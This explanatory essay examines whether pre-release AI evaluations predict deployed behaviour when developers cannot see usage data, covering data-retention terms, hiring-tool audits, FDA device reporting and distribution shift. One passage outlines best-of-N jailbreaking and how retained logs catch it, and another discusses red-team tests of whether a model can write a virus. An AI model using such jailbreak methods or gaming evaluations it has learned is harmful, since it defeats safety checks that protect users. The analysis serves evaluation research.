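# Can pre-release AI evaluations be trusted when the developer cannot see deployment data?

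## What can a developer see once its system is in use?

A pre-release evaluation is a test that the developer of an AI system runs, or pays someone else to run, before customers get the system. The testers assemble questions, cases or people, record what the system does with them, and turn the record into a score. Hospitals read these scores when they buy diagnostic software, and companies that make large language models (the systems behind chatbots) publish long lists of them at each launch. A score describes how the system did on the test, but readers usually want a forecast of how it will behave once thousands or millions of people have it. The usual way to check that forecast is to look at how the system behaves in use, which AI developers often cannot do. The requests may run through another company's computers, or the developer may have given up the right to keep them by contract.

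From here on, the *developer* is the organisation that builds the system and runs or commissions its pre-release tests. A developer that sells to customers is also a *vendor*. The *deployer* is the hospital, employer, company or agency that puts the system to use, and the *user* is the person who works with it, such as a nurse or call-centre clerk. The *evaluation population* is the set of people, cases or prompts in the tests (a prompt is the text or other input that someone gives a model). The *deployment population* is the set that the system is applied to in use. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two populations that can change performance.

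Suppose a company builds an assistant for booking dental appointments and tests it on 500 sample requests that it wrote itself, mostly in tidy English. The assistant handles 96% of them correctly, and a chain of clinics buys it. In use, one message in five comes from somebody in pain at night, typing badly on a phone. The assistant gets only 70% of those right, but still gets 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 91%, so the error rate has more than doubled, from 4% to about 9%. The developer could probably fix this quickly if it saw the night-time messages, but whether it sees them depends on how it released the assistant.

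### Chat apps and the API

A developer sees the most in consumer chat, because every message passes through its own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets users delete a conversation at any time and then clears it from back-end storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If users let the company train on their chats, it can keep them for up to five years, according to the October 2025 version of *How long do you store my data*. These chats are the most usable material a developer has for building tests from real use. But they come from people who chose a consumer product and agreed to share their chats, which few hospitals or banks do.

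Businesses more often connect through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests straight to the model. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and derived data such as the outputs of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or third parties from harm. Since March 2023 it has not used API data to "train or improve" its models unless the customer opts in. Running last month's customer requests through an unreleased model to find out where it fails is not training, but it seems to count as improving the model. Anthropic's default for API customers is similar. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it promises to delete data within 30 days, with exceptions for services that store files on the customer's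 behalf, separate agreements, enforcement of the usage policy and legal duties.

Besides abuse logs, OpenAI stores "application state", its term for whatever a feature must save to work, such as a conversation thread the customer wants to resume. Some of this data stays until the customer deletes it. For speech transcription, OpenAI lists no retention of abuse logs or application state, even on default terms.

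Customers with sensitive material can ask for *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract term that Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines as no storage of customer prompts or responses "at rest" once the request is over. Automated filters can still check a prompt while the request is being processed, but the developer keeps no copy to study later.

OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it approves. It also offers them Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs in the same way but leaves the features that need storage working. Customers on either arrangement take on responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. The "zero" has exceptions:

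- OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, whatever the contract provides.
- Saved threads, uploaded files, batch jobs and several other features may store data even for a ZDR customer.
- OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. Where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

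The prompts OpenAI can still read are not a random sample of the prompts its models receive, partly because retention depends on where customers store their data. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in a region outside the United States must get approval for these special retention controls. For Japan, India, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, that means ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. European customers have two additional options under which OpenAI retains some content. A Japanese insurer that insists on domestic storage, for example, can have it only if its prompts are excluded from the ordinary logs.

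### Anthropic's thirty-day minimum

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including for businesses that previously had ZDR. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look like noise, and a filter that doesn't store earlier requests cannot connect them.

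As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which anyone can buy, and the corresponding Mythos versions, which only approved partners can use. Older Claude models keep their earlier terms. Anthropic is phasing in a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. In the meantime, it has restored zero data retention, which it had just withdrawn, for a limited time to eligible customers who use the Fable models in their own internal business applications.

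By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations, so retention does not supply the company's evaluation teams with transcripts. Automated systems scan the conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after those systems flag it. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty prevents it. The stated purpose of these arrangements is to detect misuse, so the systems would not flag a conversation in which a model answers a pharmacist's innocent question with a subtly wrong dose.

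### Models resold through a cloud

Many businesses buy the same models from a cloud provider, in which case the company that stores the record may not be the one that built the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells Claude through a service called Bedrock. According to an expert answer on AWS's question forum, *Amazon Bedrock does the EU Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 inference profile*, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's software inside accounts that the Bedrock team runs. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot access the logs.

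Fable 5 was at first an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS's launch post also gave data sharing as a condition of access. In tests in a US region on 2 September, Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* found that Fable 5.1 required review by AWS but no sharing with Anthropic. By October, AWS's *Data retention* listed the June setting as a legacy option with no effect. AWS now keeps Fable prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. AWS retains nothing for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer picks.

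Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for every platform is thus little guide to who can see the data. On Google's cloud, too, the retained data stays with the cloud provider. Anthropic does control the data on Claude Platform on AWS, which is a separate product from Bedrock and works like Anthropic's own API.

### Installed software, phones and open weights

When a hospital or employer installs software on its own servers, the developer receives no data from it unless someone arranges it. The deployer holds the inputs and outputs, and often later information that would show whether an output was right, such as a biopsy result or a new hire's first-year review. The deployer's record-keeping rules determine how long it keeps these records and who may read them. The developer typically learns about use through support requests, any statistics the contract provides, and occasionally a joint study.

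When a model runs on people's phones or laptops, the records of its use are spread across those devices. The developer may collect crash reports or usage counts from people who agree to send them, but the prompts don't have to leave the device.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not even have a list of customers, because anyone can download the model, alter it and run it in private. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". It also makes a more general point, drawn from earlier research, that a developer does not know how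 people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Deployers do not see all use either, since staff with access to an approved AI tool may still put some of their questions to a chatbot on a personal account, where their employer cannot see them.

### Classified networks and the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using the Maven Smart System, a platform that draws on Claude and other AI tools to suggest points of interest and speed up decisions. In June, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a role in the school strike. Amodei replied, "We don't know exactly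 how these models were used," and added that he did not know what role "Claude or any other AI had" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). Claude may have had no part in the strike, which the Pentagon was still investigating when he spoke.

Anthropic had told the courts much the same in the spring. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) describes a March filing in which a company witness stated that Anthropic cannot access the prompts that military users enter and can update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. In April the company told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon deploys it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress these limits, because it was fighting the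 Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and could argue that its lack of access meant it could not sabotage the system. Amodei's June answer did not help the company in this way, so it is better evidence.

Amodei also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, a principle he thought "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that someone who does not know how a model was used cannot know whether the principle held. That seems right, because although Amodei could rely on the military's rules and its word, which perhaps both deserve trust, neither is an observation of what happened.

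A developer can still have some view of a classified deployment, depending partly on what it negotiates with the customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one that runs only in the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI rules out putting models on devices in the field, and it argues that this design lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, such as the one against mass domestic surveillance. This is OpenAI's own account of a contract it had just signed, published during a rival's dispute with the same customer, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intended than of what it does in practice.

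The table sets the forms of release side by side. Its last column concerns the developer's own use of the data to test models.

| Form of release | What is on record | How long | Who may read it | Use for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat (Claude) | Whole conversations | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years with consent to training | Anthropic, under its privacy policy | Clearest where the user has agreed to let the company improve its models |
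| API, default terms | Prompts, responses, classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | The developer, for abuse monitoring | At OpenAI, probably only if the customer opts in |
| API with ZDR | No content, apart from listed exceptions | Not applicable | Nobody, apart from those exceptions | No |
| Anthropic's covered models, bought directly | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default | Automated systems; approved reviewers through a controlled route | Stated purpose is to detect misuse |
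| Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and outputs, held by AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS staff | Not by Anthropic |
| Software installed at a hospital or employer | Whatever the deployer records, sometimes with outcomes | The deployer decides | The deployer | Only by agreement with the deployer |
| On-device model | Mostly local records | The user or device settings decide | The user | Only what users send back |
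| Open weights | Whatever each operator records | Each operator decides | Each operator | Only if operators share |
| Classified network (Claude) | Government records | Not public | The government | Not by Anthropic |

### Missing, forbidden and unlabelled data

People in the industry tend to call all of this a lack of access to data, a phrase that covers three separate obstacles, each needing a different remedy.

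One obstacle is that no record of the prompts exists. Under ZDR, prompts are not kept after the model answers, and a model running on a laptop may never save them. No later agreement can recover them, so a developer that wants to learn from them must change what the system records before people use it.

In other cases the records exist, but a contract or law restricts the developer's access to them or use of them. Examples are the Fable prompts that AWS holds, and API logs that a developer may search for abuse but may not use to improve its models. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. The remedy is new terms, or techniques that extract a statistic without exposing a conversation.

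The least-discussed obstacle is that a developer can read a full exchange and still not know whether the system did well. A transcript may show that a model told a user to restart a medication, but not what happened to the user afterward. Rao and colleagues list missing reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring and quote an earlier paper's finding that the correct labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Short retention makes this worse. If a lender learns only after a year whether a borrower repaid, a log deleted after 30 days can't be matched to the result. More access to prompts would not solve this. The developer would need the deployer to follow up on cases, link each result to the output that preceded it, and report back.

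### Why customers want developers kept out

Developers cannot see much of how their systems are used because customers chose to limit their access, and some customers want to limit it further. In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms in sensitive industries, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the data-analysis company Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, had begun to demand new guarantees or to reduce or stop their use of certain models. They feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* traced the dispute to Anthropic's June retention rule. Both developers say that by default they do not train on the data of business customers with enterprise contracts,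 but both collect metadata about how those customers use their products. OpenAI says it uses the metadata only to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. Customers complain that neither has made clear what the metadata contains.

Removing names from the data would not protect everything a customer wants to keep private. In *Customer data for AI use*, the technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records. The vendor removes employees, customers and serial numbers, but a system could still learn from the remaining data that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown three weeks later. A competitor would pay for that pattern. Brown calls the danger a "knowledge leak", in which lessons from the records end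 up in a product that every rival can buy, even though the documents themselves are not passed on. The system keeps what it has learned even if the source files are later deleted.

Brown's argument is about training and is weaker as an objection to evaluation. A developer that runs a manufacturer's old prompts through a new model and counts the errors puts none of the manufacturer's knowledge into the model's weights. Some of that knowledge could still leak, because the developer will presumably fix the errors it finds, and it learns from them what the manufacturer was working on. Even so, a customer could sensibly refuse training but allow evaluation. OpenAI's standard terms, which treat training and improvement together, do not offer that choice.

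The firms that object most strongly to data retention also do the work that least resembles consumer chat. If they move to zero data retention (ZDR), older models or their own servers, the traffic a developer can still read will come even more from customers with little confidential data. If the developer builds its next test from that traffic, the test will include few prompts from chip designers or defence contractors, and the developer will have to write such prompts itself or ask firms for them.

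## Who decides which people and cases a system is tested on?

A developer that cannot take test cases from real use of its product must get them from another source, which it usually chooses itself. It may use records it already holds, chats from users who agreed to share them, prompts its staff wrote, or a study it paid for. Each source leaves out some of the people who will later use the product or gives others too much weight, and the score depends on which source the developer chooses.

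### How cases get into a test

Most tests start with data the developer already has. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers train a model on historical data and then test it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) or on historical data held back from training. The held-back data usually comes from the same hospitals, customers and years as the rest, so a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner can still pass.

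Self-driving car tests have a similar problem. Under California's older reporting rules, companies testing on public roads told the state how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. But Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the companies also chose the vehicles, routes and surroundings, so the disengagement rates reflect those choices as well as the software. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse.

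Consent also skews which people a test covers. Consumers who let a company learn from their chats differ from those who refuse, and someone asking about a divorce or a diagnosis probably has more reason to refuse than someone asking for a recipe. Job applicants can often decline to state their sex or race, and an audit that compares those groups then has to leave out anyone who declined.

Testers also pick cases because they are hard. If the developer of the dental assistant from the previous section filled half its test with night-time messages from people in pain, the assistant would score 83%, below the 91% it achieves in use. Testing on hard cases can also make a new model look better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose each model fails on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one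 about 95%.

Some people and cases are left out of testing because they are awkward to include, such as a blurred scan that fails to load or a message in a language nobody on the team reads. Clinical trials also exclude people on purpose. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) identified 34 registered trials of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant patients, nearly all the trials excluded children, and many excluded people who did not speak English. Trial organisers can have sound safety reasons for these exclusions, but a doctor may still use the same device in an obstetric emergency.

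Money influences all of these choices. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a health start-up far more for getting FDA clearance than for showing that patients benefit. This can skew the evidence even if nobody cheats, because once a company has a score good enough for clearance, a further study at poorer hospitals costs money and may produce a lower score.

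### New York City's rule on whose data counts

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. While the city was drafting the detailed rule, the research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, read the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers", but the final rule lets employers do much less.

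The auditor's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

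The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) divides the data for an audit into two kinds. *Historical data* come from employers' or agencies' own use of the tool on candidates, and *test data* are everything else. An audit must normally use historical data. Three worked examples in the rule show when an employer may depart from its own records:

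| Position of the employer or agency | Its own records alone | Records pooled with other employers' | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it for six months and has too few records | Not enough | Allowed if it hands over its six months of records | Allowed |
| Has used it for three years and has enough records | Allowed | Allowed if it hands over its three years of records | Not allowed |

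An employer that relies on test data must explain why it did not use historical data and how the auditor obtained or generated the test data. This is sensible for a new tool, which has no users yet and can be audited at first on borrowed or synthetic data. The employer has less reason to use such data as its own records build up.

Pooling weakens the rule because an employer that contributes records may publish the combined result, however small its share of the pool. Suppose ten employers use one tool, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each. Every employer advances 400 men. Nine of them advance 380 women, a ratio of 0.95, and the tenth advances 240, a ratio of 0.6. Together they advance 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,660 of 10,000 women, so the tenth employer may post the pooled ratio of about 0.92 on its website instead of its own 0.6.

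The vendor may also choose whose records go into the pool. In one of DCWP's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers. The rule doesn't specify which employers the vendor must include.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Two firms can use the same software and have different duties if one gives the score more weight than anything else and the other treats it as one factor among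 several. Some employers may also have had audits that the students missed, or may not have used such a tool at all.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which they used. Some of the test data had no connection with any applicant, and in at least one case the auditor made up candidates' scores with a random number generator. Such scores do not depend on sex or race, so with enough made-up candidates every group's results come out about equal, regardless of how the real tool treats each group.

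In reports based on historical data, readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Those analyses may have pooled data from several employers, which the rule permits, but an applicant to JetBlue still cannot learn from such a report how JetBlue's own screening treats people.

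Missing demographic data creates even more doubt. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, and in several audits these people far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to count them but leave them out of the ratios. DCWP's worked example lists 390 Black applicants, 170 of them selected, for an impact ratio of 0.84, along with 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

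Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits that gave the number of missing people. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely in practice. When they assumed that the missing people had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure was 28%, which is still too high for a published ratio just above 0.8 to be reassuring. Auditors may also skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the comparison.

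For tools that give scores, the rule requires comparing how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants learns little from this, because two groups can reach the top half at the same rate but the top tenth at very different rates.

The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, some of these concerned the data and methods, and others the auditor's independence.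 Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and carried out the ones with the repeated HireVue results. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The result of even an honest audit with complete data depends on which stage of hiring the auditor examines. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed candidates through Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs the impact ratio was 0.786, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The study concludes that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 would have cleared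 the system. This slightly overstates the law's weakness, because the law counts who moves forward at the step where the tool is used, so an auditor could examine shortlisting. But the auditor would not have to separate jobs by salary, and so could easily miss the gap.

### Medical devices

The FDA publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorises, and these summaries are often the best public record of whom the maker tested. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. They found that:

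- 81.6% did not give the number of test sites. Where a summary gave one, the median was four.
- 53.3% did not give a sample size. The median among the rest was 300 people, but the range ran from five to 374,160.
- 95.5% gave no demographic characteristics of the people tested.

Reporting has improved since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that, for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% of summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. In an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023, 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. A hospital that serves mainly Black or Asian patients would still find no information on patients' race or ethnicity in about five out of six of the 2024 summaries.

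Part of the explanation is how devices reach the market. Nearly all go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker does not have to run an independent clinical study for each new device, and the older product may itself have had little clinical testing. The 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found equal 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they looked for registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial that a summary did not mention.

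If a public summary omits a detail, that does not prove that the FDA never asked for it. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, stress that what a manufacturer submits, what the reviewers evaluate and what the agency publishes are different things, partly because of confidentiality. The counts are therefore weak evidence about how carefully the FDA reviews devices, but strong evidence about what a hospital can find out before it buys one. The FDA's adverse event database does not supply the missing information either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that reports in the database contain nothing on how representative the training and validation data were.

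Software built into hospital record systems falls under separate federal rules. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified record systems to give hospitals details of the predictive tools they supply, including how well the data behind them represented different groups of patients. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. A hospital buying such software would be wise to require the disclosures in its contract, so that it still receives them if the federal rule changes.

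### When hand-picked cases are the right choice

Developers have good reasons to choose test cases themselves, most obviously that a new product has no users. A first test on borrowed or invented cases can show whether the product works at all and whether a small trial is reasonable, but not how often the product will fail at a particular hospital. The developer should replace it with a test on that hospital's records once they exist.

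Makers of general-purpose AI have a harder version of this problem. The maker of a device that reads chest scans can at least name the patients it is for. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that language model developers can't do the same, because people use the models in ways nobody foresaw during development. Until a developer knows who its customers are and what they ask, it has no population for a test to match, so calling the test "representative" means very little.

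Rare failures are another good reason to choose test cases deliberately. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A developer that writes 500 prompts to provoke the failure might see it 50 times, enough to study the cause and check a fix. But that 10% failure rate doesn't measure how often users will encounter the problem. To estimate that, the developer needs to know how common such prompts are in deployment.

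Developers also like to keep a test unchanged for years. If last year's model got 90% and this year's gets 94% on the same questions, the gain can't be due to easier questions. Vadlamani and colleagues credit this kind of comparison with much of the field's rapid progress. It also helps a developer choose between two versions or notice that an update has broken something. But the developer learns what is on the test and can build for it, deliberately or not. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the emissions laboratory.

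Letting an outsider choose the cases would reduce the temptation, but outsiders often lack the data. Lin, Guo and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. A study of its safety could measure crashes against 7.14 million miles driven because Waymo had the mileage, which public crash databases do not record. In New York, employers and their auditors typically cannot see the vendor's training data or how its tool works. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to choose the cases but write down beforehand where they will come from, which ones it will drop and why, so that an outsider can check whether it followed the plan.

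## What can a test score say about people who were not in the test?

A developer that writes down how it plans to choose cases makes its test easier to check, but the test still covers only those cases. How far the result applies to other people depends partly on what the developer wants to claim.

### Failure rates, rankings and capabilities

A failure rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an AI assistant fails on 2% of requests from fluent English speakers and 20% of requests from everyone else. If fluent speakers send 90% of the requests in the test, its failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If they send only half of the requests in deployment, the rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

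The ranking of two models can also change with the mix, though less easily. A rival assistant that errs on 5% of requests from fluent speakers and 8% of requests from the others would make more errors in the test (5.3% against 3.8%) but fewer in deployment (6.5% against 11%). This can happen only if each model is better for a different group, and usually one model is better nearly everywhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of image-recognition models on old and new populations of everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and found that a model's accuracy on the old population strongly predicted its accuracy on the new one. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides.

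Rankings can also reverse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) deliberately assembled 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled photographs on which models that had scored higher on the original test tended to score lower. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) found a reversal in a benchmark that researchers already used. The benchmark tests whether software can fill in missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, but its makers had kept only 41,105 of the 112,199 relevant meanings. The model DistMult narrowly beat another model, ConvE, on the benchmark, but ConvE won when the models had to choose among all the meanings. This was the only reversal in 15 comparisons, and it appeared on one measure of accuracy but not on another. A buyer can probably trust a large lead to hold for cases outside the test, but shouldn't put much weight on a small one.

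Li also measured how much a model's score drops when its own failures help determine which questions are on the test. This happens because some benchmark makers run a panel of models on a pool of questions and keep only the questions that few of the models answer correctly. On a set of coding tasks, counting a model's own results in the selection lowered its score on the remaining tasks by about four points with a panel of eight models, and by 0.4 points with a panel of 96.

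A claim that a model *can* do something doesn't depend on who uses the model. If a tester gets a chatbot to write a working computer virus and can do it again, the chatbot can write viruses, however strange the prompt was and however few users would think of it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a testing procedure reports a false success 5% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 20. Kaur also shows that if the prompts that work are rare, a failure hardly changes the odds, because testers would probably have failed with a capable model too.

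A failed attempt to draw out a behaviour is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability when the testers have shown that their method works. Suppose the method succeeds on 90% of models known to be capable and appears to succeed on 10% of models that aren't. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capability by nine. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable comparison models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

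### Kinds of shift

Statisticians write P for the evaluation population and Q for the deployment population. Each case has an input, x, such as a scan or a message, and a correct answer, y, such as whether the patient is ill. The populations can differ in several ways:

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely as before to have a given answer. A dental clinic may get more messages at night, for example, while a message that would have meant an emergency by day still means one.
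- In *label shift*, the share of each answer changes, but the cases with that answer look the same as before. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- The relation between input and outcome can itself change, which researchers often call *concept drift*. If the clinic stops treating emergencies, "Can I come in tonight?" needs a different reply.

A developer cannot tell from the inputs alone which of these has happened. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 chest scans. 400 of the 500 scans that show a shadow come from ill patients, as do 50 of the 500 that don't. The model labels every scan with a shadow as ill and every other scan as healthy, so it raises 100 false alarms, misses 50 ill patients and is wrong 15% of the time. At a new hospital, only 20% of scans show a shadow, and nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

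If this is covariate shift, a shadow still means illness 80% of the time. The model errs on 20% of the scans with shadows and 10% of the rest, so its error rate is 12%. If it is label shift, ill and healthy patients each show shadows as often as they did before. Two in 11 healthy patients, or about 18%, had shadows, so in a hospital where 20% of scans have shadows, only about 2.6% of patients can be ill. Most of the shadows are then false alarms, and the model's error rate is 18%. If the relation between shadows and illness has changed, the error rate could be anything.

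*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can work out a model's accuracy in deployment without an assumption about how the correct answers there relate to the inputs, even if they know everything about the test population and every deployment input. No method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift between test and deployment, because a method that is accurate under covariate shift can be wrong under label shift.

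A hospital that has diagnoses for some of its own patients can do better by carrying out an *external validation*, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that its developer didn't use to build it. A bad result may be hard to interpret, since the hospital may simply have sicker patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving more weight to the patients who resemble those in the original data. If the model still does badly, either it learned quirks of the original data or the relation between input and outcome has changed. The paper tests this approach on Dutch records, with models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure. In several settings, a model did poorly overall but, once patients' characteristics were taken into account, did as well on some subgroups as in its original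 tests. In others, a model did acceptably overall but had serious weaknesses in particular subgroups. A hospital that plans to treat all of these patients needs both the weighted and unweighted results, since patients unlike those in the original data are part of its deployment population.

### What an alarm means when the condition is rare

The best-known effect of label shift is in medical screening. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of ill people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. A doctor with a flagged patient mostly wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are ill. The table shows what happens when 1,000 people take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

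| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 88% | 90% |

When the condition becomes ten times rarer, the alarms go from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though overall accuracy rises slightly. A developer that tests in a specialist clinic and sells to family doctors could therefore truthfully report that 67% of its product's alarms were correct in testing, even though six out of seven are wrong when those doctors use it. For the same reason, *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* warns against comparing two products by their predictive values unless the makers tested them at the same prevalence.

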